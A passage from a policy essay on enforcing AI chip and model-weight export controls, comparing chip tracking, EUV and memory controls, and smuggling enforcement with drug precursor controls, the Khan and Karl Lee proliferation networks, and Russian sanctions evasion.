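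Tracking may also put off foreign buyers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, citing American calls for location tracking. Chinese distrust matters less for chips that China can't legally buy, but buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf might also prefer untracked chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that BIS now has to choose between broad restrictions and widespread smuggling, and that checks would let it approve more exports. A Malaysian buyer might well prefer a tracked chip to a refused licence. That argument fails if BIS adds the checks without making licences easier to get.

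Cost is the weakest objection to timing checks. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the chip software would cost less than $1 million to write and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is about the price of 23 B300 servers in the United States. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the Act's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but engineers have demonstrated a basic version on H100 chips. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia staff had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do it.

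### Why nobody can check on a copied file

Every check on a chip relies on the chip being in only one place. If inspectors find it in Kuala Lumpur, it isn't in Shenzhen. Model weights can be copied, so an inspector who finds them on a licensed host's servers learns nothing about whether another copy exists elsewhere.

Timing a reply can't locate weights either. A chip's signing key can stay secret inside the hardware, but a secret written into a weight file is copied along with the file. Weights can't reply unless a program runs them, and the thief chooses that program and can delete any part that reports back to the developer. The developer may recognise a stolen model from its answers if the thief offers it to the public, but has nothing to examine if a government laboratory runs it on its own machines.

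Developers and governments can instead check the places where weights are supposed to be. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. An inspector could verify who has access to the files and how much data can leave the building, but could not rule out that someone had copied the weights before the inspection.

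## Input controls: restricting what a producer cannot replace

End-use checks can reveal that smugglers have moved an American chip, but they do nothing about chips that China makes itself. Governments target those with input controls, which restrict the materials, parts or machines needed to make a product. Drug agencies have the most experience with these controls. Some of the chemicals they control are precursors, which become part of the drug, as ephedrine does in methamphetamine. Others only help process it, as potassium permanganate does with cocaine.

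Making a drug's ingredients more expensive barely changes its street price, so a control on them has a large effect only when producers can't get enough at any price. Suppose producers can get only half as much of a chemical as they need, and output halves. If the elasticity of demand is −0.5 at every price, the street price has to quadruple before buyers want only half as much of the drug.

Controls on an input are unlikely to cause a shortage if many companies sell it or if producers can easily use something else. They work better against large producers. Someone making methamphetamine at home can collect enough cold medicine from a few pharmacies, while a big laboratory needs quantities that only a wholesaler can supply. The government of the country where the suppliers operate also has to cooperate, because no other government can inspect them or close them down.

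### Methamphetamine in 1995

In 1995 the DEA closed two companies that may have supplied more than half of the precursors for methamphetamine made in the United States. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the drug's price tripled afterward and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

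The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity and hospital admissions nearly recovered within 18 months, as producers found other sources. If admissions fell by half and then recovered at a steady rate over 18 months, the closures prevented about as many admissions as normally occur in four and a half months.

The size of the price rise is less certain than the disruption itself. In an earlier editorial, *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, Reuter and Caulkins (2003) pointed out that a federal price series showed no increase in 1995. A four-month jump might not show up in a national average. But they also reported that the share of men arrested in San Diego who tested positive for methamphetamine fell from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996, which is hard to explain if nothing happened to supply.

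### Why most precursor controls failed

The 1995 closures were among the more successful controls. In *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025) reviewed 26 studies of 37 interventions, nearly all of them against methamphetamine, and judged 14 of the interventions effective and 23 ineffective.

Some of the controls that failed targeted chemical products that drug producers weren't using. A 2005 American rule covered commercial mixtures containing acetic anhydride, which is used to turn morphine into heroin, but heroin makers seem to have rarely got the chemical from those mixtures. Other failed controls targeted small producers. In the remaining cases, suppliers switched to new sources or routes.

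American limits on sales of cold medicine show how the last two problems combine. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimated that state laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. They found no change in price or consumption, because imports from Mexico replaced the lost production. A study in the review estimated that these imports offset 62% to 83% of the price rise the laws would otherwise have caused.

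The Czech Republic tried a similar control in 2009, when most of its methamphetamine came from small domestic producers. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) found no fall in poisonings and a growing role for organised crime.

Controls worked more often near the top of the supply chain. Both closures of companies that diverted chemicals were effective, as were five of the ten controls on wholesalers. Only seven of the 25 controls on retail sales were effective, and even that count overstates their success, since it includes laws that reduced the number of laboratories without making the drug scarcer.

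The controls that did work lasted for very different lengths of time:

| Control | Drug | Main effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law on chemical wholesalers, 1989 | Heroin | Price up 93%, purity down 40% | 2–5 years |
| The same law | Cocaine | Price up 36% | 1–2 years |
| The same law | Methamphetamine | Purity down 17 percentage points | Purity began to recover after 3 years |
| US company closures, 1995 | Methamphetamine | Price tripled | 4 months for price, about 18 for purity |
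| US control on sodium permanganate, 2006 | Cocaine | Price doubled, use in the past year down 32% | Little recovery after 5–8 years |

The longest-lasting effect followed the 2006 rule, which also covered a substitute. The 1989 law had covered potassium permanganate but not sodium permanganate, which can replace it. American production and exports of sodium permanganate surged in the early 2000s.

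However, the biggest effects on cocaine are also the hardest to attribute to chemical controls. Reuter and Caulkins note that in August 1989 the Medellín cartel assassinated Colombia's leading presidential candidate, and the Colombian and American governments then attacked the cocaine trade directly. Emergency-room cases linked to marijuana fell by about a third in the same period, though growing marijuana requires no precursors. In 2006 Mexico began its campaign against traffickers, and Colombian cocaine production fell over the following years. The review rates seven of its 26 studies as having a high risk that other events like these affected their results.

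### Fentanyl and China's chemical suppliers

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid far stronger than heroin, has been a much larger test of input controls. During the first Trump administration, China restricted the finished drug, and Mexican groups began to make it from Chinese precursors. Annual US deaths from synthetic opioids peaked at 76,000 in 2023 and had fallen by more than a third by the end of 2024.

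Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, suggest that a major disruption of the fentanyl supply, possibly tied to Chinese government actions, caused much of the fall. Petrova (2026), in *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock*, summarises their evidence:

- The average purity of fentanyl powder seized by American authorities fell from about 25% in early 2023 to 11% at the end of 2024.
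- The number of fentanyl seizures fell by 37% between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024.
- Users of the online forum Reddit began complaining of a fentanyl "drought" in July 2023.
- Opioid deaths in Canada started to fall in the third quarter of 2023.

The Canadian evidence matters most for identifying the cause because Canadian producers import precursors and make fentanyl at home, while Americans mostly get the finished drug from Mexico. A border crackdown or a war between Mexican cartels would have left Canada's supply largely unaffected, so a shortage in both countries suggests a problem with the chemicals that Canadian and Mexican producers both buy from China. The DEA reported in 2025 that some Chinese suppliers had become wary of selling controlled precursors abroad.

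The main difficulty with crediting the joint crackdown for the fall in opioid deaths is timing. China and the United States announced it in November 2023, months after deaths began to fall, and a shortage of chemicals should take time to reach users because producers keep stocks. Humphreys thinks China may have started enforcing earlier. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026), the Brookings scholar Vanda Felbab-Brown doubts this, because relations were tense at the time and Beijing would have wanted to publicise its enforcement.

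Other critics point to differences within the United States. *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026) reports that the death rate peaked before mid-2023 in 45 states, and as early as 2020 in eight of them. *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, a reply to the supply-shock paper, notes that the correlation between purity and deaths was only 0.37, which means that changes in purity account for about 14% of the variation in deaths. Still, Dasgupta's data show that in every region, deaths fell fastest in 2024, which fits a national shock on top of declines that had begun earlier.

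The magazine Filter, in *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction*, objects that weaker drugs don't prove a smaller supply. This criticism is less convincing, because if dealers sold as many bags as before with half as much fentanyl in each, they would have sold half as much fentanyl.

There are also rival explanations. Dowell, Nataraj and colleagues (2025), in *Why have overdose deaths decreased?*, argue that the number of people at risk had been shrinking since 2015, but that the spread of fentanyl hid the effect by making drug use deadlier. Once fentanyl had replaced most heroin, deaths began to reflect the smaller number of users. Some researchers blame the pandemic for a temporary surge in deaths that was bound to fade. Peter Reuter co-wrote the supply-shock paper, but seven months later Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the sources of the decline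 in US drug overdoses*, still called the decline "largely a puzzle". They argue that wider access to treatment and to naloxone, which reverses overdoses, can't explain a fall of about half in fentanyl deaths.

Urine tests of drug users offer a separate check on supply. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* found that fentanyl levels in new patients' urine at a Chicago clinic fell each year from 2023 to 2025, while morphine levels held steady. If patients had been using less of every opioid, morphine levels should have fallen too.

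Newer results suggest that the shortage has ended in at least one region. Tanz, Whitley and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations*, found that fentanyl levels in the urine of patients in the western states fell by 59% between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, then rose by 268% over the next two years, to about 50% above their early 2023 level. The rise partly reflects western users switching from counterfeit pills to powder, which is usually stronger, but producers who were still badly short of precursors would have struggled to supply the powder. Levels in the other regions remained 34% to 65% lower than in early 2023.

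A supply shock probably caused part of the fall in deaths, and China's controls are a plausible but unproven cause of the shock. If they did cause it, the effect lasted about a year and a half in the West and more than three years elsewhere, longer than the effects of most controls on methamphetamine precursors.

### Lithography machines

Chip-making meets the conditions for an input control much better than drug-making does. A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019.

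In *From Reaction to Strategy*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Harithas compares these machines with the chips they help make. A single freight box holds 609 of Nvidia's leading chips, and the company shipped more than a million in 2023. ASML sold 53 EUV machines that year. Each needs 13 truck-sized containers and 250 crates, and buyers depend on ASML for installation, repairs and spare parts, so a smuggler who obtained one would still need ASML's engineers to keep it running. Harithas found far less evidence of smuggling for the machines than for chips, and wants enforcement to concentrate on the machines, their parts and their servicing.

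The control leaves Chinese factories with an inferior substitute. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older deep ultraviolet machines and prints some layers in several passes, which is slow and costly. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the process that Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until 2030.

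The EUV control has lasted seven years, longer than nearly every drug control in the review. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet made a working chip. Epoch AI expects that China won't have usable machines of its own until after 2030. Machines sold before the rules tightened are a bigger weakness in the control, because SMIC makes Huawei's chips with them.

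### High-bandwidth memory

An AI chip also needs memory that can supply data as fast as the processor uses it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this by stacking memory chips and connecting them to the processor through thousands of tiny wires. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. American controls on HBM sales to China took effect in December 2024.

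Chinese companies had already stockpiled more than 10 million stacks, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026, so the control would have taken about two years to take full effect. A drug laboratory can also stockpile chemicals if it hears about a new rule in time.

Epoch AI estimates where Huawei is getting memory for the 1.5 million chips it will make in 2026:

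| Source of memory | Huawei chips |
|---|---|
| Slower, ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Together these chips have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s. That is just under 4% of Nvidia's output for the year, which was equivalent to 23 million H100s, but more than Epoch AI's median estimate for two years of smuggling into China. Comparing computing power alone overstates how useful Huawei's chips are, because its software is much less mature than Nvidia's. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips.

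With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make just under a million H100-equivalents in 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply to Huawei would cost over $40 billion, nearly five times the value of all the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers took to China in 2025. Even then, Huawei would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

The memory control will probably weaken sooner than the one on EUV machines. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same two years, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from 2.7 times to 9 times, mainly because Huawei can't get better processors made. Controlling both inputs therefore protects against the failure of either one, much as the 2006 rule on cocaine chemicals protected against substitution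 by covering the substitute.

### Do controls speed up Chinese production?

Critics argue that the controls speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. Chinese AI companies that can't buy enough Nvidia chips have more reason to use Huawei's, and Epoch AI thinks their feedback could improve Huawei's software. CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, may raise the number of silicon wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028.

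Some of this would have happened anyway. Beijing set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first American controls on AI chips, and it has recently restricted imports of chips that Washington was willing to let companies sell. Nobody can observe how fast Chinese production would have grown without the controls.

But the acceleration would have to be enormous to cancel out the controls this decade. Before the restrictions, China bought roughly a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre products. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, and a fifth of that would be almost 20 million. Even if the controls caused all of Huawei's production with Chinese memory that year, they would have added less than one million H100-equivalents. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million.

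The critics have a stronger case about the 2030s. A Chinese industry with its own machines and memory would be permanently out of reach of American export rules, and Huawei could sell to other countries that Washington wants to restrict. Their objection also applies more to controls on chips, which give Huawei customers, than to controls on EUV machines and HBM, which limit how many customers it can supply.

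### Centrifuges and Kemp's argument

Nuclear history gives a more general reason to doubt that input controls can last. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it at very high speed, and for decades exporters have restricted the special metals, bearings and machine tools used to build one. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp examined centrifuge development in twenty countries. He argued that a small team with fairly ordinary engineering skills can build a simple centrifuge, so a determined state can get around supply controls even without a smuggling network like Khan's. He thought governments should put more effort into reducing states' desire for nuclear weapons.

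A simple centrifuge is much easier to make than an EUV machine, which relies on specialist suppliers in several countries. Crude centrifuges are also good enough, since several thousand of them can enrich enough uranium for a bomb in about a year, and that bomb is as dangerous as one made with the best centrifuges. Quality usually matters more for chips, because a Chinese company with 2022-level hardware has to compete against rivals using much faster chips.

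Kemp's argument applies better to AI if the danger comes from models above some fixed level of ability, such as being able to help design a weapon. On paper, Huawei's output for 2026 has about 55 times the computing power of the chips Meta used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. Better training methods also keep reducing the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability. The controls on machines and memory can't prevent China from training such a model or running a stolen one, but they can limit how many such models Chinese companies train at once, how many users they serve, and how soon they reach the next level.

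## Procurement networks: smuggling on behalf of a state

A government that can't make a controlled good, or can't make it soon enough, can pay smugglers to buy it abroad. A procurement network is a small group of skilled brokers who buy for a known customer, usually a state, whereas in an illicit market many sellers compete for many buyers. When police jail a cocaine dealer, another usually takes over the customers. A broker who knows which workshop can make a vacuum valve, and which customs office won't ask about it, should be much harder to replace. Arresting leaders should therefore disrupt a network more than a market, but a government may be able to protect its brokers from arrest.

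### The Khan network's factories

A. Q. Khan built his network to supply Pakistan's own centrifuges. In August 1975 a physicist at Pakistan's embassy in Belgium approached a Dutch company about the inverters that control centrifuge motors, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). By 1987 Khan was selling as well as buying. Iran was his first major customer, according to Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*. In the mid-1990s Iran received 500 old-model centrifuges, which together could make about a quarter of a bomb's worth of uranium a year.

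Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a better model, enough to enrich uranium for about ten bombs a year. Each centrifuge has around a hundred different parts, so the order required about a million parts. The network divided the work among workshops in several countries. A typical workshop imported the metal and equipment it needed, made its parts and sent them to Dubai with a false end-user certificate. Workers there repacked the parts for Libya.

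Few of the people involved spent long in prison. Most of the outcomes below come from Albright and Rietz's *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, and the Tinner brothers' sentences come from Swissinfo's *Tinner family avoids jail*.

| Supplier | Contribution | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A. Q. Khan, Pakistan | Old centrifuges and designs | Pardon, several years of house arrest |
| B. S. A. Tahir, Dubai and Malaysia | Money and coordination | Four years' detention in Malaysia without charge |
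| SCOPE, a Malaysian factory | Aluminium parts, 15% of Libya's total | No prosecution |
| Workshops in Turkey | Motors, power supplies, magnets | No conviction by 2012 |
| Gotthard Lerch, Germany | Pipework to feed uranium gas into the machines | Sentence of 5½ years, about two served |
| Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges, South Africa | Construction of that pipework | Sentences of up to 18 years, cut to five years of mostly house arrest |
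| Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, Switzerland | Valves, other parts and expertise | Two years suspended for the father; 50 and 41 months for the sons, already served before trial |

The South African pipework alone weighed 200 tons and was worth about $33 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*.

Khan's network escaped notice partly because the components it needed looked like ordinary engineering parts and many suppliers didn't know what they were for. Malaysia had capable factories and weak export controls. Turkey and South Africa belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members promise to control nuclear exports, but this helped Khan because companies there could buy from other members with hardly any checks.

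Governments also ignored warnings. Western intelligence agencies suspected by the early 1990s that Pakistan was helping Iran, and in the mid-1990s inspectors in Iraq found an offer from Khan to Saddam Hussein's government. Pakistan denied everything, and Washington often gave other issues priority in its dealings with Pakistan.

By 2000 American intelligence had partly penetrated the network. On 4 October 2003 the German ship BBC China, bound for Tripoli, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in Italy. American and Italian officials removed five containers holding thousands of centrifuge parts, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023). The parts were the fourth shipment from the Malaysian factory. Turkish parts on the same ship went on to Libya, because nobody had told the officials about them.

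The seizure showed Libya how much the Americans and British knew. Two months later Muammar Gaddafi gave up the weapons programme, and Libya handed over the Turkish parts too. Traffickers who had five containers of cocaine seized would have lost only that shipment, but this seizure helped persuade the network's most ambitious customer to quit and exposed its suppliers. Other pressures on Gaddafi also mattered, and much of his equipment had barely been unpacked.

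Punishing the suppliers was harder because the evidence was spread across several countries. Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate* reports that German prosecutors could not show that Lerch knew his work was for a Libyan bomb. Pakistan did not let outsiders question Khan. Albright and Rietz count more than 50 key people in the network, most of whom were never tried. The Tinners received 25.6 million Swiss francs, nearly all from Tahir, and were given short sentences and ordered to pay fines and legal costs.

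### Karl Lee

Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman who went by Karl Lee, sold missile materials to Iran from the port city of Dalian. Arnold and Salisbury (2023), in *Can the U.S. Use Its Long Arm to Stop a Technology Hemorrhage?*, trace his activities over nearly two decades and rank them second in scale only to Khan's. Lee started as a middleman and later shipped goods including graphite, gyroscopes and accelerometers from his own factories.

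The United States sanctioned Lee's main company in 2006 and Lee himself in 2009, when Manhattan prosecutors also indicted him on 118 counts. According to *The talented Mr Lee* (Gibson, 2024), that case began after an associate in South Africa mistakenly sent a payment through Citibank. Lee carried on through front companies, many of them using his main company's address. The U.S. Department of Justice counted more than 165 dollar transactions worth over $8.5 million between 2006 and 2014.

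In April 2014 federal prosecutors indicted Lee again, and the State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest. The government also seized $6.9 million, although Lee's money was in China. Foreign banks keep correspondent accounts at American banks to handle dollar payments, and American law lets the government take an equivalent sum from the foreign bank's account, leaving that bank to recover the money from its customer. The seizure equaled about four-fifths of the dollar trade that prosecutors had counted, but Lee could still do business in other currencies.

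Lee seems to have gone to prison in China in 2019, though Krzyzaniak (2023) calls the evidence circumstantial in *Karl Lee's Network Lives On*. A neighbour told undercover journalists that Lee was in jail, his older brother couldn't reach him, and American officials who had often talked about him stopped doing so. China has never confirmed that he was imprisoned. Arnold and Salisbury think a secret deal between the Trump administration and Beijing put him there. If they are right, 13 years of sanctions, indictments and forfeiture made Lee poorer, but it took diplomacy to remove him.

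His network continued without him. In 2023 American prosecutors charged an associate, Xiangjiang Qiao, with supplying Iran until September 2022 with a dense graphite used in rocket nozzles. The graphite came through a company whose factory Lee's family still controlled, with his younger brother owning 76% of it. Removing a leader probably does less damage when the factory, the customer and the host government all stay in place. Khan's associates, by contrast, lost their hub and their Libyan customer at about the same time.

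Lee was also working for Iran. Arnold and Salisbury doubt that China or Russia would give up a broker buying for its own government, so Lee's imprisonment is a poor guide to how Beijing would treat a chip smuggler.

### Russia's electronics after 2022

The data on how controls affect a state buyer are much better for Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments banned exports of thousands of products to it. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) compares banned goods with goods that remained legal, before and after the invasion. It uses Russian customs records, which list both where a good was made and which country shipped it.

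Russia's direct imports of banned goods from the sanctioning countries fell by 55%. Imports of the same products from friendlier countries, such as China and Turkey, rose by nearly 150%. Almost all of that increase was rerouted goods made elsewhere, and about two-thirds of it had originally come from the sanctioning countries. Total imports of the banned products fell by 27% through 2023, so the increase from friendlier countries made up for about half of the direct loss. Russian companies that had relied on these imports lost 14% of their revenue.

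The decline looks steeper for the 50 types of goods that matter most to Russia's weapons makers. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) found that the value of these imports had fallen by more than half, while China's share of them rose from 25–30% to 75–85%. Russia increased its imports in only one category, computer-controlled machine tools, which it needs to make weapons at home.

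Those figures come from what exporting countries report, and exporters who fear sanctions have reason to hide sales. Kossek and Stewart (2024), in *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?*, compared both sides' records for integrated circuits. Exporters recorded sales in 2022 and 2023 at a third to a half of their earlier level, while Russia recorded imports rising from between $50 million and $150 million a month before the war to nearly $300 million in December 2023. A similar mismatch appears in the server trade between Malaysia and China, where the importer declares shipments that the exporter hides. The weight of circuits reaching Russia fell only slightly, so the controls seem to have raised the price of these small, easily hidden parts much more than they cut the quantity.

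*From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) measures that price using other countries' export data. The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025) and Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* give the study's detailed figures. Miller's *The Impact of Semiconductor Sanctions on Russia* measures the price only for semiconductors, and Tom's Hardware's *Nearly 90% of chips used in Russia come from China* gives the prices per kilogram.

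| Measured by | Goods | What Russia paid |
|---|---|---|
| Korhonen and Simola | Controlled goods from China | 87% more in 2024 than in 2021; other countries paid 9% more |
| Korhonen and Simola | Controlled goods from 14 countries | 75% more in 2024 than in 2021; no change for other imports |
| Miller | Semiconductors | $2,730 a kilogram in 2023, up from $1,411 in 2021 |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | War-critical goods from China | About four times what China's other customers paid in 2025 |
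| Risinger and Hilgenstock | War-critical goods from all suppliers | Less than 50% above the world price for most of the war |

The fourfold price is the least reliable measure of the controls' effect. Russia was already paying China more than other buyers did in 2021, perhaps because it bought better versions of the same goods, and Risinger and Hilgenstock make no claim about causes. A rough doubling in price is the best summary for electronics.

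Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, found the controls less effective. Countries outside the sanctions had fully replaced the lost supply for two-thirds of strategic products, though at higher prices. This share gives a cheap connector the same weight as an expensive radar part, which may explain why it differs so much from the fall in value.

Ball bearings show how little a state at war responds to price. Between 2021 and 2024, the value of China's bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% while the volume fell by 13%, so the price roughly doubled. If Russia's needs had stayed the same, that would imply a price elasticity of demand of roughly −0.2. But its needs grew, so demand could be somewhat more responsive to price than that.

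### What a state buyer can do

Libya paid even more freely. The CIA believed that Khan had charged Libya $100 million, and when American officials mentioned the figure, the Libyans replied that they had thought the price was $200 million. Some of the goods were of such poor quality that Khan had to replace them.

A state can also wait. Albright and Hinderstein thought that Libya needed another four or five years to assemble its plant, and a centrifuge designed in the 1970s would still have enriched uranium by then. An AI chip that arrives four years late is two generations old, so delay hurts a chip buyer much more than it hurt Khan's customers, even if the buyer has unlimited money.

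The third advantage is protection from the state. Pakistan pardoned Khan, and China left Lee alone for more than a decade. Russia's security service, the FSB, itself apparently ran a procurement network in Estonia. When the United States sanctioned Russian buyers, new companies replaced them. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Chinese Export of Restricted High Priority Battlefield Items to Russia* found that only 15 of the 50 largest Russian importers of restricted goods were under sanctions.

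### Is the Chinese chip trade a network or a market?

Chip smugglers have some of the same protection. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, as Epoch AI notes, so a dealer in Shenzhen has little to fear from either government. Of the four people charged in the Super Micro case, two are at large, including Steven Chang, who managed the company's Taiwan office. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan or China.

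But much of the evidence points to ordinary commerce, and shelter alone doesn't make the trade a state programme. China has dozens of known dealers. In the diversion cases Epoch AI collected, the chips went through middlemen, who sold to whoever could pay. One broker arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 chips for a maker of electrical appliances. Because the order was so large, Nvidia sent staff to check that the equipment was properly installed.

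Beijing's import policy is even harder to reconcile with a state smuggling programme. The Chinese government has restricted imports of chips that Washington was willing to license, including the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. A government desperate for computing power would have let them in, although it might still want smuggled Blackwell chips, which are better.

The best evidence that Beijing directs the trade is the prosecutors' allegation that some of the Super Micro ring's customers had ties to the Chinese military. But a military laboratory can buy from the same dealers as everyone else, and Beijing can benefit from the trade without directing it, by leaving it legal.

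The trade seems to be a market at the Chinese end and closer to a network at the supply end. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases dominate Epoch AI's database, though reporters and investigators may have missed many small dealers. Arrests should do the most damage at the supply end, because an executive who can get $2.5 billion of orders past a server maker's compliance staff is harder to replace than a dealer in Shenzhen.

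If the buyers are commercial, enforcement should also work better. When the price rises far enough, an appliance maker will rent chips, settle for older ones or give up, whereas the Russian army's suppliers kept buying at double the price. High prices would deter much less if the Chinese government took over the purchasing. Even then, it would have more trouble finding sellers than Russia has, because Russia mostly buys ordinary electronics that thousands of distributors stock.

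### What Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan have done

Malaysia had few controls on such exports when Khan's factory operated there. The United Nations Security Council responded to his network in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to control exports that could help make weapons of mass destruction. Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in 2010.

In July 2025 the Malaysian government used that law to require a permit, with 30 days' notice, for anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips or moving them through the country. It acted days after reports that Washington was drafting chip restrictions on Malaysia, and during negotiations over American tariffs. Smugglers who label servers as something else won't apply for a permit, but the rule makes their shipments an offence in Malaysia, which gives its customs officers a reason to stop them. The officers made their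 two announced seizures the following year.

In February 2025, Singapore police charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would receive servers worth about $390 million. Ministers had said that Singapore was not obliged to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, so prosecutors used an ordinary criminal law that treats the sellers as victims. An anonymous tip started the investigation. At the time of the charges, American officials were asking whether the Chinese developer DeepSeek had obtained Nvidia chips through Singapore, whose economy depends on its reputation as a trading hub.

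Taiwan has the strongest motive of its own to enforce chip controls on China, which claims the island and threatens to take it by force. In June 2025, after it emerged that TSMC had unknowingly made chips for Huawei, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted customers. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors brought their own case over smuggled B300 servers.

American pressure seems to be the best explanation for Malaysia's action, which may last only as long as Washington keeps using chip access and tariffs as leverage. Resolution 1540 can't replace that pressure, because it doesn't cover AI chips as such and China could veto a resolution that did. The Khan case is also a reason to judge enforcement by arrests rather than laws, since his network operated in Turkey and South Africa even though both had promised to control nuclear exports.

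### Using intelligence agencies

Customs officers at Taranto knew which five containers to seize because intelligence agencies had told them. In *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence*, Chung (2025), a former American intelligence officer, proposes similar help for enforcing chip export controls. Chung argues that BIS mostly punishes violations after the fact and receives intelligence in one-off reports. Chung would place about ten analysts from the CIA, the National Security Agency and similar bodies inside BIS to map smuggling routes and shell companies, warn sellers, and share findings with Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

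Companies might tell BIS less if they thought intelligence staff were reading their compliance reports, so Chung proposes keeping the reports from those staff. American agencies are not allowed to spy to benefit particular companies, and uncertainty about what this rule prohibits makes them cautious. Chung also concedes that the Commerce Department has to promote exports as well as restrict them, which better intelligence would not change.

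The more serious objection is that intelligence agencies and prosecutors want different things. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan so they could keep watching him. He later supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya.

The Tinners' case shows how recruiting informants can make it harder to prosecute them. In June 2003 the family signed a $1 million contract with a CIA front company to work against the network. When Swiss prosecutors investigated them, the Bush administration lobbied for lenient treatment, and the Swiss government secretly destroyed about 900,000 files of evidence. Prosecutors rebuilt the case from copies, but a full trial might still have collapsed, so the judges accepted a plea bargain they thought too mild. Albright and Rietz still consider the recruitment a success, and fault the later attempt to block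 the prosecution.

Chips can be smuggled in large quantities while investigators are still watching a network. In the Super Micro case, $510 million of servers allegedly reached China in about three weeks, so another month of surveillance at that pace would have let through some $700 million more. BIS can act without waiting for a trial, and it put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the front company long before prosecutors announced charges. Intelligence is most useful for prompting holds like that, because BIS can stop a shipment without revealing a source in court.

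A state that wants model weights can use its own hackers instead of brokers. Intelligence agencies may be the only ones who can then find out that a foreign government holds a copy, by intercepting its messages or recruiting someone who has seen the model run. They can then warn the developer but can't get the weights back.

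## Source security: preventing the theft itself

A developer can't recover stolen weights, so it has to prevent the theft. Source security means protecting a good where it is made or stored. It covers locks, guards, passwords and the records that would show an owner that something is missing. Border detection looks for goods that have already been stolen.

The United States has paid to guard nuclear material at its source and to install radiation detectors at foreign borders, often in the same countries. Harrington (2016), then a senior official at the Energy Department agency that ran the programmes, told Congress that guarding material at its source was the first line of defence. The department had added the detectors as a second line because smuggling continued.

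### How nuclear thefts came to light

The IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, has collected governments' reports of lost, stolen and illegally traded radioactive material since 1993. By the end of 2025 its Incident and Trafficking Database listed 4,626 incidents, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The IAEA connects 359 of them with trafficking or malicious use. It could not determine the intent in 1,120, and it thinks the other 3,147 probably had innocent causes, such as careless disposal.

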